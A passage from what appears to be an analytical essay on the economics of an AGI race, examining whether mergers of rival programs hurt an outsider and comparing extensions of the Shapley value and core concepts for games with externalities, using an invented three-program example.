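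A small calculation shows how fewer rivals might lead to more caution. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm weighs the proportional increase in profit from going a little further against the growing hazard. Suppose profits are shares of a prize, and a firm's share is proportional to $e^{at}$, where $t$ is its technology and $a$ measures how much a lead pays. When $n$ firms are tied, a small advance raises a firm's share at the proportional rate

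$$a\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rational firms never continue past the point where the hazard reaches this rate, and note that the argument extends to more firms. Three tied firms may continue until the hazard reaches $2a/3$, but two stop by $a/2$, a quarter lower. A merger that turned three equal firms into two would therefore make the race safer for the firm left out, provided the merged pair advanced no faster than a single firm.

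Effort also costs money, which the race table ignores. In a textbook contest, where each racer's chance equals its share of total spending, $n$ equal racers each spend $(n-1)/n^2$ of the prize and gain $1/n^2$ of it on average after costs. Going from three racers to two cuts total spending from two thirds of the prize to a half and raises each racer's average net gain from a ninth to a quarter. The merged pair again counts as one ordinary racer here. In the race table, where B and C become as strong as A by merging, the merger would leave A better off only if A saved more than 42 in costs, about a quarter of the prize.

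But a merger also changes how close the race is, which can have the opposite effect on effort. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners peaks when two states are nearly level. A has twice the capability of either B or C, so a merger between them would give it an equal rival. If parity makes both sides reckless, $s_2$ could be lower than $s_3$ even though there are fewer racers, and A would be hurt by both the loss of its lead and the drop from $s_3$ to $s_2$. A merger of A and B would instead create a lead of 3 to 1, and C might at least get a safer race. The results on the number of firms mostly compare racers of similar size, so they do not show which effect is stronger when laggards unite against a leader.

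Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI under safety risk. First-mover advantages can cause a race to the bottom, but firms may also delay to free-ride on what their rivals learn from experiments. Two merged firms would have no reason to wait for each other. If they then experimented sooner and others could see the results, their merger would benefit an outsider.

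### Leaks between programs

That last case depends on knowledge crossing the boundary of a coalition. To see how leaks affect the sign, suppose every program can use a fraction $\lambda$ of the other programs' combined capability. Keep $r = 3$ and the fixed 20% risk. A's effective capability is $2 + 2\lambda$ in both structures. B and C each have $1 + 3\lambda$ when separate, and their coalition has $2 + 2\lambda$.

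Leaks reduce A's lead over separate rivals because they help the weaker programs more. Against united rivals, A's chance stays at one half. When $\lambda = 0.2$, A is worth 88 against separate rivals instead of 112, and the merger lowers that value by 18 instead of 42. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.42, the merger helps A. With complete leakage, all three programs are equally capable, and the merger raises A's chance from a third to a half by removing a competitor. For B and C, the merger's effect changes sign at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5.

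Gan considers ideal open source, where every lab publishes its findings immediately. The labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds. In the model, they slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

These calculations assume that a merger leaves the leaks unchanged, but merged allies might well stop leaking to outsiders. If B and C did so but could still use a fifth of A's capability, A would have capability 2 against their 2.4 and would be worth about 51. That is 37 less than the 88 it was worth before the merger, nearly as large a loss as in the original race.

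Secrecy also makes restraint harder. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. The chance of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can keep to a safe pace. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating on a safe pace becomes more attractive. A club that kept its best systems internal would put an outsider in that rival's position.

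In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader deliberately leaks some discoveries to a laggard, which in return agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. This can work where a cash payment would fail, because the laggard keeps enough knowledge to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Such sharing gives an outsider some of the benefits of a coalition without membership.

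### What the race models include

An externality of the kind at issue needs at least three players, since otherwise the outsider's rival has nobody to merge with. Many AGI race models have only two. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, give two countries a choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating. The country that gets there first receives $F$, and the other receives $L$. If either accelerates, both bear a cost $k$. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance $x$ of being first, with $x$ below one half. Both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did, when

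$$(0.5 - x)(F - L) > k$$

For instance, if being first is worth 80 more than being second and $x$ is 0.3, the left side is 16. If the shared cost is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 16, mutual restraint is also stable, but each country has to trust the other to choose it.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country causes the full harm and that a second adds nothing. If the same assumption held for three countries, the risk would be the same with two racers as with three, as in the race table, so pooling alone would determine whether the merger hurts or helps the coalition. They list the assumption among the model's limitations, along with the possibility that coming second is better.

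Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the US and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other even though mutual cooperation would give the highest growth. Adding cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two symmetric players, though it notes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-player assumption on the grounds that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. The assumption is reasonable for studying whether two superpowers would pause, but a two-bloc model can't show what happens when middle-sized programs join forces, because it fixes each bloc's membership in advance.

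*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race among any number of companies, which is rare in recent work. Each company moves forward 1 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it doesn't. The leader after a hidden number of rounds wins the prize, and tied leaders share it. Unsafe development raises only the company's own risk of a setback, so there is no shared danger for a merger to reduce.

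| Model | Racers | Bearing on a merger of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Several separate teams | Fewer teams can mean less danger, which helps the outsider |
| Stafford and Trager | Two states | No merger possible; shared knowledge can replace racing |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | No merger possible; a second accelerating country adds no danger |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Two players | No merger possible |
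| Root | Two countries | No merger possible |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | No merger possible; parity encourages racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms, with one result for more | Fewer equal firms stop sooner, which helps the outsider |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two firms | No merger possible; secrecy makes restraint harder |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Varying number of separate firms | Fewer firms mean less speed and danger, which helps the outsider |
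| Gan | Varying number of separate labs | Fewer labs mean less danger, which helps the outsider |
| Choi and colleagues | Separate firms | Either sign, depending on whether firms rush or wait |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | Any number of separate companies | One competitor fewer, but no less shared danger |

None of these models assigns worths to coalitions that race against outsiders, so none derives the sign directly. Where they vary the number of racers, the results mostly favour the outsider, because they concern danger and effort. The extra strength that rivals gain by pooling pushes the other way, but comparing industries with different numbers of similar firms largely hides it. The negative sign in the race table therefore rests on assuming that returns to pooling are steep and that risk doesn't depend on the number of racers. This is plausible for states that fear being overtaken,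 but the race literature hasn't established it.

### Does the winner take everything?

Another assumption of the race is that losers get nothing. Roussel and colleagues describe the stakes with a number $W$ that runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If A gets 175 when it wins and $(1 - W) \times 175$ when it loses, and the risk of disaster stays at 20%, the merger of B and C lowers A's expected payoff by $42W$. A smaller advantage from winning therefore reduces the harm to A, but the merger never benefits A.

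When extra racers bring extra danger, $W$ does affect the sign. The merger hurts A only if

$$\frac{s_3}{s_2} > \frac{1 - 0.5W}{1 - 0.2W}$$

At $W = 1$, the cut-off is 0.625, as before. It rises to 0.83 at $W = 0.5$ and to 0.94 at $W = 0.2$. A program that would do fairly well even if it lost has more to lose from a disaster and less to lose from being beaten, so it would welcome its rivals' merger for a smaller reduction in danger.

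The argument for a high $W$ is that the winner could gain what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. AGI could automate most labour, including AI research, and the resulting economic and technological superiority could become military superiority. If AI systems improved themselves quickly enough, even a short lead might grow into an unbeatable one. Stafford and Trager similarly argue that the winner of this race might dominate its rivals more completely than the winners of past arms races did.

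Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough to control rivals. Progress may be continuous, in which case control would require a very long lead. Such a lead could be hard to get. If additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing ahead, and a laggard can also train its system on the leader's outputs. Current security cannot stop well-resourced states from stealing a model. A state that feared domination might sabotage the leader's data centres or even attack them. Military strength also depends partly on large numbers of weapons, which software alone can't produce.

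They allow for the opposing view that the leader might pull away, since AI systems that found more efficient training methods could then find still better ones. The strength of this feedback is probably the main crux. If it is strong, both $W$ and $r$ are high, and the merger of A's rivals seriously hurts A. If copying and theft are easy, $W$ is lower and $\lambda$ is higher, and both reduce the harm.

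Sabotage is harder to classify. It makes a decisive lead less likely, but two rivals may be better able to carry it out after merging, so their merger could hurt A even if nobody could ever dominate.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes opposing views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capability to more people. A fundamental change in the nuclear balance fits a contest with a winner. If AGI mainly spread destructive capability, much of the danger would come from how many actors had it, and a state outside a coalition might care less about who won than about how many separate programs there were.

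## Extending the Shapley value when outsiders matter

The Shapley value gives each player its average marginal contribution, but in the race between programs A, B and C, a program's marginal contribution depends on what it does after leaving a coalition. For example, B's contribution to a coalition with A is 23 if B races alone after leaving and 65 if it joins C. Economists have extended the Shapley value to such games in several ways, which differ mainly in what they assume about outsiders. The four extensions compared here give A between about 91 and 113 of the 175 that a single project of all three programs earns. As before, these figures are illustrations, not estimates. All four extensions assume that the grand coalition forms and divides its full worth among its members, so they don't directly apply to a club that leaves a program outside.

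### Contributions and externality effects

When a member of one coalition moves to another, de Clippel and Serrano treat the move as two steps. The member first leaves and stands alone, and the loss to its old partners at this point is its intrinsic marginal contribution. It then joins the other coalition, and any further loss to its old partners is an externality effect. For B's move from A to C, this gives

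$$\underbrace{135 - 70}_{\text{total effect, } 65} = \underbrace{(135 - 112)}_{\text{intrinsic contribution, } 23} + \underbrace{(112 - 70)}_{\text{externality effect, } 42}$$

The 23 is what B's membership added to the coalition. The 42 is harm that B and C cause by merging. The merger requires C's agreement as much as B's, so it is debatable whether a rule should credit B with all 42.

Young proved in 1985 that, for games without externalities, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, anonymity (players' names don't affect their payoffs) and marginality (a player's payoff depends only on its own marginal contributions). He did not need to assume additivity or the null player axiom.

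De Clippel and Serrano tried the same approach with externalities. Their weak marginality axiom lets a player's payoff depend on the total effect of every move it could make. With three players, each payoff can then depend on seven numbers. For A they are:

- 105, its contribution to the grand coalition
- 121 or 130, its contribution to a coalition with B, depending on whether A then stands alone or joins C
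- 121 or 130, its contribution to a coalition with C, depending on whether A then stands alone or joins B
- 112 or 70, its worth alone, depending on whether B and C are separate or together

Many rules satisfy efficiency, anonymity and weak marginality. For example, one can define each program's worth alone as a weighted average of its two entries in the race table, with weight $q$ on the entry in which the other two have merged, and then apply the ordinary Shapley formula. The three axioms hold for every $q$, including negative values. They also hold if the rule adds certain transfers, such as giving 6 to any program that loses more than 20 when the other two merge and taking 3 from each of the others. In the race, A would receive the 6. This rule isn't linear, because the transfer jumps from 0 to 6 once the loss passes 20. Singling out one extension therefore requires a stronger axiom than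 weak marginality.

### Watching programs leave one by one

Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2018), in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, reverse the usual process, in which players join a coalition one at a time. All the players start at a meeting point and leave one at a time in random order. Each player who leaves either stays alone or joins a group already formed outside, with fixed probabilities. A player's contribution is how much the worth of the group at the meeting point falls when that player leaves, and the player's payoff is the average contribution over all orders and groupings.

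Shapley's four original axioms provably select exactly one value once we fix the probabilities of where a player goes after leaving a coalition. These probabilities must not depend on the players' names, and a null player is now one whose average contribution to every coalition, calculated with those probabilities, is zero. Much of the disagreement between extensions is therefore about where leavers go rather than whether Shapley's axioms still make sense.

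In the race, only the program that leaves second can choose between standing alone and joining a program that has already left. The first to leave finds nobody outside, and the last contributes what it is worth on its own. Suppose C leaves first, which lowers the worth at the meeting point from 175 to 135, and B leaves next. B's contribution is 23 if it stands alone and 65 if it joins C.

| Order of leaving | A, if leavers stay apart | A, if leavers unite | B, if leavers stay apart | B, if leavers unite |
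|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 112 | 70 | 23 | 65 |
| B, C, A | 112 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 121 | 130 | 14 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 121 | 130 | 40 | 40 |
| A, B, C | 105 | 105 | 56 | 65 |
| A, C, B | 105 | 105 | 14 | 5 |
| Average | 112.67 | 101.67 | 31.17 | 36.67 |

C is as capable as B, so it gets the same average. If the leavers unite with probability $q$, the payoffs lie between these columns:

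$$\text{A: } 112.67 - 11q \qquad \text{B and C: } 31.17 + 5.5q \text{ each}$$

A's payoff falls as $q$ rises because A is the program hurt most when the other two merge. Raising $q$ from 0 to 1 lowers a program's payoff by one third of the difference between the harm it suffers when the other two merge and the average harm those two suffer when their own rivals merge. For A, this is $(42 - 9)/3 = 11$. If mergers hurt all three programs equally, $q$ would not affect their payoffs.

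### The externality-free value

Setting $q$ to 0 means everyone outside the coalition stands alone. Pham Do and Norde (2002) proposed the resulting value in *The Shapley Value for Partition Function Form Games*. It gives A 112.67 and B and C 31.17 each. They derived it from efficiency, symmetry, additivity and a null player axiom. Their null player earns nothing alone and adds nothing to any coalition it joins after standing alone. Such a player gets nothing even if it could hurt one coalition by moving to another.

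De Clippel and Serrano found a problem in the proof and gave a different one. They also derived the same value from efficiency, anonymity and a stricter marginality axiom, under which a player's payoff depends only on its intrinsic contributions. They call it the externality-free value.

With this axiom, A's worth of 70 against a united B and C cannot affect anyone's payoff. B's and C's payoffs don't depend on it because it isn't used to calculate their intrinsic contributions. The three payoffs always add up to 175, so A's payoff can't depend on it either. A would still get 112.67 if its worth against a united B and C were zero.

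That is hard to accept as a final answer, since A's weakness against united rivals seems relevant to what A can claim. Macho-Stadler and colleagues describe the externality-free value as a reference point, not a recommendation. In its favour, it doesn't reward B and C for harm they could do to A by combining. It also has some support from bargaining theory. In certain bargaining procedures that lead to the ordinary Shapley value, a player whose proposal fails goes off alone. De Clippel and Serrano point out that the same procedures lead to the externality-free value when there are externalities, and that other rules for failed proposers would lead to different values.

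The externality-free value favours A only because the externality in the race is negative. Pham Do and Norde give an example with positive externalities, in which three players earn nothing when separate and 10 together. Players 1 and 2 earn 2 as a pair, as do players 1 and 3, while players 2 and 3 earn 3. When the other two merge, player 1's earnings rise from 0 to 2 and player 2's from 0 to 1, but player 3 still earns nothing. The externality-free value gives the players 3, 3.5 and 3.5 respectively. Giving equal weight to the cases where the outsiders are merged and separate would raise player 1's share to 3.25 and lower player 3's to 3.25.

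### McQuillin's value

McQuillin's 2009 value sets $q$ to 1, so all outsiders form one bloc. A gets 101.67, and B and C get 36.67 each. In the race, this gives each coalition its worst-case worth, because a merger of outsiders always hurts the coalition. With positive externalities, treating outsiders as one bloc would give each coalition its best case.

Macho-Stadler and colleagues set out McQuillin's axioms, the most distinctive of which is recursion. His rule gives payoffs for every coalition structure from which bargaining might start, treating each coalition as a single player. These payoffs form a new partition function. Recursion requires the rule to give the same payoffs when applied to this new function. This is reasonable if the players know the rule in advance, because each position is then worth the payoff the rule assigns to it.

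In the race, suppose bargaining starts with A facing a united B and C. Each side can earn 70, and joining forces adds 35, so each side gets 87.5. If it starts with A and B facing C, the pair gets $135 + 17.5 = 152.5$ and C gets $5 + 17.5 = 22.5$, and likewise for A and C facing B. Using these figures as the new worths, A gets

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(87.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(152.5 - 22.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(152.5 - 22.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(175 - 87.5) = 101.67$$

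which is what it got the first time. The externality-free value does not pass the same test. Applied to its own payoffs, it lowers A from 112.67 to 107.17, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 101.67.

The drawback of recursion is that McQuillin's value does not depend on any entry in which outsiders are divided. Even if B and C had strong reasons to stay apart, A's 112 would not affect the result. According to Macho-Stadler and colleagues, McQuillin offers two readings of this. Either a fair rule ought to ignore those entries, or no rule can use all the information in a partition function and also satisfy his axioms.

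### The averaging value

Macho-Stadler and colleagues proposed a value that takes every grouping of the outsiders into account. Feldman had suggested the same value in 1996 without deriving it from axioms. It replaces the worth of each coalition $S$ with a weighted average over all the structures $\pi$ that contain $S$, then applies the ordinary Shapley formula. With $n$ players in total and $s$ in the coalition, the weight on structure $\pi$ is

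$$\frac{\prod_{T \in \pi,\ T \neq S} (|T| - 1)!}{(n - s)!}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of players in $T$. When A is alone, B and C are separate with weight $0! \times 0!/2! = 1/2$ and together with weight $1!/2! = 1/2$, so $q$ is one half. A's worth alone becomes the average of 112 and 70, or 91, and the figure for B and C becomes 9.5. The payoffs are

$$\text{A: } \tfrac{1}{3}(91) + \tfrac{1}{6}(135 - 9.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(135 - 9.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(175 - 70) = 107.17$$

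$$\text{B: } \tfrac{1}{3}(9.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(135 - 91) + \tfrac{1}{6}(70 - 9.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(175 - 135) = 33.92$$

and C gets the same as B.

Many other weights are compatible with efficiency, linearity, a strengthened symmetry axiom and a dummy player axiom. A dummy player earns nothing alone, and no coalition's worth depends on which coalition the player joins. An axiom called similar influence singles out these weights. It can be illustrated with two games between A, B and C in which the grand coalition earns 1. In the first game, A also earns 1 alone if B and C are together. In the second, A earns 1 alone if they are separate. Every other worth is zero. Similar influence requires B and C each to get the same payoff in both games, since they affect A only through how they group themselves. The mixture rule pays B and C $1/3 - q/6$ each in the first game and $1/3 - (1 - q)/6$ each in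 the second. These payoffs are equal only if $q$ is one half.

The weights also match a random process called the Chinese restaurant process. Players enter a restaurant one at a time, and each newcomer is equally likely to sit next to any player already there or to take an empty table. The tables are the coalitions, so the chance that a newcomer joins a coalition is proportional to its size.

Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, use the restaurant process to make another case for the averaging value. Each game without externalities has a single number, called the potential, that falls by exactly a player's Shapley payoff when we remove that player. The potential equals the expected total worth of all the coalitions when the process groups the players at random. Casajus and colleagues extend this property to games with externalities.

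In the race, the restaurant process puts all three programs together with probability 1/3 and gives each of the four other structures probability 1/6. The potential is therefore $175/3 + 4 \times 140/6 = 151.67$. If we remove A, it can no longer join B or C in a coalition under study, but it remains an outsider whose position affects them. B and C are worth 9.5 each when separate and 70 in total when together, and the process makes the two groupings equally likely, so the potential without A is $19/2 + 70/2 = 44.5$. A's payoff is the difference between the two potentials, 107.17.

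Casajus and colleagues prove that only the averaging value both has a potential that is the expected total of a random grouping and gives null players nothing. The result still holds if monotonicity replaces the null player condition. The externality-free value and McQuillin's value also satisfy monotonicity in the race, but they lack such a potential. How much this matters depends on how much one cares about that link to the original Shapley value.

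In their 2025 paper, Casajus and colleagues rely on balanced contributions, a principle that is easier to defend as fair. It requires that removing one player changes a second player's payoff by as much as removing the second would change the first's. Removing B raises A's payoff by 1.08, from 107.17 to 108.25, and removing A raises B's by the same amount, from 33.92 to 35. The averaging value is the only value that satisfies both balanced contributions and efficiency.

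This result depends on how one defines removal. The paper assumes that a removed program is equally likely to stand alone or to side with any other outsider. If it always stands alone, the externality-free value satisfies balanced contributions, as de Clippel and Serrano showed, and both changes are 3.83. If it always sides with the other outsider, McQuillin's value satisfies the principle in the race. The principle therefore supports the averaging value only if one already accepts that value's treatment of outsiders.

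A weight of one half also does not reflect what B and C would gain by merging. In the race they would gain 42, which suggests that a merger is more likely than not. But if the weights depended on such gains, the rule would generally violate additivity.

### Bounds on a program's payoff

De Clippel and Serrano also asked how far apart reasonable extensions can be. They strengthened weak marginality into monotonicity, which requires that if all of a player's marginal contributions, including the externality effects, are at least as large in one game as in another, its payoff is too.

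To find the most A can get, compare the race with an imaginary game without externalities in which A's position is as good as the table allows. A alone is worth 112, and B and C alone are worth only 5 each. A's contributions in this game are at least as large as in the race. Because the imaginary game has no externalities, Young's result applies, and A must get its ordinary Shapley value there. Monotonicity means that A can't get more than that in the race. The lower bound uses the least favourable entries, 70 for A and 14 each for B and C:

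$$\text{upper: } \tfrac{1}{3}(112) + \tfrac{1}{3}(135 - 5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(175 - 70) = 115.67$$

$$\text{lower: } \tfrac{1}{3}(70) + \tfrac{1}{3}(135 - 14) + \tfrac{1}{3}(175 - 70) = 98.67$$

The same method gives B and C between 28.17 and 39.67 each. Any rule that satisfies efficiency, anonymity and monotonicity must therefore give A between 56% and 66% of the project's worth. This rules out an equal split, which would give A 58.33, or a third of the worth.

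De Clippel and Serrano measure the effect of externalities as a deviation from the externality-free value. A rule that respects the three axioms can lower A's payoff by up to 14 from that value but raise it by no more than 3. B can gain up to 8.5 or lose up to 3. A's possible gain comes entirely from the harm that mergers do to B and C. If B and C were each worth 14 alone in every structure, A could get at most 112.67. The reverse holds in de Clippel and Serrano's public-good example, where only player 1 can benefit from a merger of the others and no monotonic rule gives it less than its externality-free payoff.

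### Myerson's value

Myerson published the earliest extension in 1977, and it lies outside these bounds. For player $i$, the formula that Macho-Stadler and colleagues report is

$$\sum_{(S,\pi)} (-1)^{|\pi|-1} (|\pi|-1)! \left[ \frac{1}{n} - \sum_{\substack{T \in \pi,\ T \neq S \\ i \notin T}} \frac{1}{(|\pi|-1)(n-|T|)} \right] v(S,\pi)$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of coalitions in the structure. For A in the race, this comes to

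$$\tfrac{1}{3}(175) + \tfrac{2}{3}(70) - \tfrac{1}{3}(112) + \tfrac{1}{6}(135 + 135) - \tfrac{1}{3}(70) - \tfrac{1}{3}(5 + 5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(14 + 14) = 90.67$$

The first 70 is A's worth when B and C form a coalition, and the second is the worth of that coalition. B and C each get 42.17.

The 112 enters A's payoff with a minus sign. If this entry rose to 115 because A became stronger against separate rivals, and nothing else changed, A's payoff would fall by 1. That violates monotonicity, so the bounds don't apply to Myerson's value.

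With three players, Myerson's formula equals the mixture rule with $q = 2$. The externality-free value counts A alone as 112. McQuillin's value subtracts the 42 that A loses when B and C merge, and the averaging value subtracts half that loss. Myerson's value subtracts the full loss twice and counts A alone as $112 - 84 = 28$, far below the 70 that A earns even against united rivals. B and C each count as $14 - 18 = -4$. Skibski and colleagues require their leaving probabilities to lie between 0 and 1, so their theorem doesn't cover this case.

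| Value | $q$ | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 | 112.67 | 31.17 |
| Averaging | 1/2 | 107.17 | 33.92 |
| McQuillin | 1 | 101.67 | 36.67 |
| Myerson | 2 | 90.67 | 42.17 |
| Bounds | | 98.67 to 115.67 | 28.17 to 39.67 |

The double subtraction comes from Myerson's carrier axiom, which he combined with symmetry and additivity. A group of players is a carrier if every coalition's worth depends only on which members of the group it contains and on how the structure looks after we separate the group from everyone else. The members of a carrier must together receive the grand coalition's whole worth. Without externalities, this is Shapley's own axiom, which means that irrelevant players get nothing.

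With externalities, the axiom can treat influential players as irrelevant. In the small game where A earns 1 alone if B and C are together, A by itself is a carrier, so it gets 1 and the others get nothing. Yet B and C could reduce what A earns alone to zero by separating. In the game where A earns 1 alone if B and C are separate, A is not a carrier, and Myerson's value gives A nothing and B and C one half each, although A is the only program that can earn anything by itself. Macho-Stadler and colleagues call this treatment of dummy players problematic. Skibski and colleagues add that a player can get a negative payoff when it belongs to the only coalition with any worth.

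The main argument for Myerson's value is that it needs so few axioms. Symmetry and additivity are as unobjectionable here as in Shapley's original work, and the carrier axiom is a natural translation of Shapley's. For a race, however, a rule that penalises A for being strong against divided rivals is hard to justify.

### Four or more programs

With three players, a program acting alone faces only two possible groupings of outsiders, so several proposals coincide. According to Casajus and colleagues (2024), Bolger's 1989 value and Albizuri, Arin and Rubio's 2005 value both match the averaging value for up to three players. Hu and Yang's 2010 value treats every complete coalition structure as equally likely. In the race, this makes $q$ two fifths and gives A 108.27.

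The proposals give different results when a fourth program joins. Suppose program D also has capability 1 and the rules of the race stay the same. A alone is then worth 101.8 if its three rivals are separate, 65.9 if two of them have merged, and 32 if all three have. The proposals combine these figures as follows before applying the Shapley formula.

| Value | Weight on all separate | Weight on each of the three ways to pair two rivals | Weight on all united | A's worth alone |
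|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 1 | 0 | 0 | 101.8 |
| Hu and Yang | 4/15 | 1/5 | 2/15 | 70.9 |
| Albizuri, Arin and Rubio | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 66.3 |
| Averaging | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 60.6 |
| McQuillin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32.0 |

The averaging value puts more weight on large blocs because a player who leaves the coalition is more likely to join them. In Bolger's version, the player is equally likely to join any existing bloc or to stand alone. If two outsiders have already merged, the next player to leave joins them with probability 2/3 under the averaging value but 1/2 under Bolger's. Which value is more realistic presumably depends on whether states prefer to join the larger of two alliances or to balance against it.

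The extensions also differ in how many estimates they need. The externality-free value and McQuillin's value each use only one worth per coalition, or 1,023 figures for ten programs. With the same ten programs, the averaging value uses all 562,595 entries of the partition function. A modeller who has to consult experts to estimate each entry may care more about this difference than about any axiom.

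Once the entries are known, approximating a payoff takes fairly little computation. Skibski and colleagues draw a random order of leaving and a random grouping, record each player's contribution, and average over many draws. For 15 players, they estimate that an exact calculation would take almost four hours. Their method took under seven seconds and guaranteed an error of at most 0.1, in test games where a coalition earned on average no more than one unit per member. The number of draws needed depends on how widely a player's contributions vary. In the race, A's contributions range from 70 to 130, so by their formula about 6,000 draws would put the estimate within 1 of the true payoff with 99% confidence.

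Exact calculation can be much harder when a modeller describes a game with a short list of rules instead of a full table. A rule might give a coalition containing A an extra 10 if B and C are together outside it. Skibski (2019), in *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities*, studied two such formats. McQuillin's value is quick to compute in both, and the externality-free value in one. The averaging, Hu–Yang and Myerson values are #P-complete in both, meaning they are as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast general method. Skibski also cites a third format, based on decision trees, in which all five values are quick to compute. For the handful of states that could plausibly build AGI, computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle in any format.

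### Choosing an extension

Program A would do best with the externality-free value, while B and C would want $q$ to be as high as possible. So even if the programs agreed that the Shapley value is fair, they would still disagree about how to extend it.

The parties could choose a value based on what outsiders would probably do. Any two programs in the race gain by merging, so outsiders are more likely to unite, which favours McQuillin's value. But if a merger cost 50, more than any pair gains from it, no pair would merge against the remaining program, and the externality-free value would fit better. The averaging value is a compromise for parties who can't agree on a forecast.

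However, a forecast may be the wrong basis if the aim is to reward contributions. One could object that B and C shouldn't get a larger share of a joint project just because they could have combined against A. One could equally object that A can get 112 only if its rivals fail to cooperate, and that A has no special claim to benefit from their failure. The axioms make this disagreement precise but can't resolve it, since each side can cite an axiom that supports its view.

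In this example, switching from the externality-free value to McQuillin's moves a moderate amount from A to the others: 11, or about 6% of the project's worth. If the chance of winning depended on the square of capability instead of the cube, the shift would be 4.67, because mergers would hurt A less. That change would also lower A's externality-free payoff from 112.67 to 100.33, so an error about the exponent could matter as much as the choice of extension.

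The Shapley value can therefore be extended to cases where outsiders matter. Once the parties settle how to treat outsiders, Shapley's axioms again give a single division, though some programs might still prefer to leave rather than accept it. But his original axioms don't determine how to treat outsiders, so the parties have to choose, and any of them can contest the choice.

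## Which divisions are stable depends on what a leaving group expects

Even a fair division can fail if some program would do better by leaving. The core excludes such divisions, but in the race A has to predict what B and C would do next to tell whether leaving would make it better off.

Game theorists call a leaving group's prediction of how the others will respond a conjecture. In the invented race, whether any stable division exists depends on this conjecture. The race's figures illustrate the method and are not estimates.

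### Four conjectures

Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, studied agreements between countries on cross-border pollution. They called the behaviour of non-members "a major unsolved problem" in the theory of the core for economies of this kind. Four answers are common:

- Alpha: the outsiders do whatever hurts the leaving group most, even at their own expense.
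- Gamma: the outsiders split into single players.
- Delta: the outsiders form one bloc.
- Recursive: the outsiders regroup in whatever way serves their own interests.

*Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983) introduced the gamma and delta conjectures, and Chander and Tulkens based their core on the gamma conjecture. Chander points out that Hart and Kurz considered only a single member leaving a coalition, while later writers apply the names to any group that leaves the grand coalition.

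Another conjecture is that the outsiders keep their existing grouping. *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities* (Abe and Funaki, 2018) describes the resulting core as the most myopic version. When a group leaves the grand coalition, this conjecture gives the same answer as delta, because the remaining players were already together.

### Stable divisions of the race

Each pair has only one worth, whatever the conjecture. With 175 to divide, these worths limit what each program can get:

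- A and B can earn 135 together, so C gets at most 40.
- A and C can earn 135 together, so B gets at most 40.
- B and C can earn 70 together, so A gets at most 105.

Since B and C get at most 80 between them, A gets at least 95. By the same reasoning, B and C each get at least $175 - 105 - 40 = 30$.

A program that leaves alone faces two outsiders, so its worth does depend on the conjecture. Under delta, A expects 70 and B and C expect 5 each. All three already get more than that under the limits above, so these conditions rule out no further divisions. The core consists of every division of the 175 that gives A between 95 and 105 and B and C between 30 and 40 each, such as 101 for A and 37 each for B and C.

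Under the gamma assumption, A expects 112 from leaving and won't accept less to stay. That leaves at most 63 for B and C, who can earn 70 by leaving together. No division satisfies both demands, so the core is empty.

| Conjecture | What A expects alone | Stable payments to A | Stable payments to B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 70 | 95 to 105 | 30 to 40 |
| Gamma | 112 | none | none |
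| Delta | 70 | 95 to 105 | 30 to 40 |
| Recursive | 70 | 95 to 105 | 30 to 40 |

The gamma core is empty because it combines two claims that are each reasonable but rest on incompatible assumptions about whether B and C are able and willing to cooperate. A demands 112 on the assumption that B and C would separate, while B and C demand 70 because they could leave together.

The delta core is awkward too, because no stable division gives A more than 105, and A can expect 112 if the three programs race separately today. A would join only because it expected B and C to unite if it refused. B and C would together receive all 35 that the single project adds, plus at least 7 of what A can expect now.

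### Letting the outsiders choose

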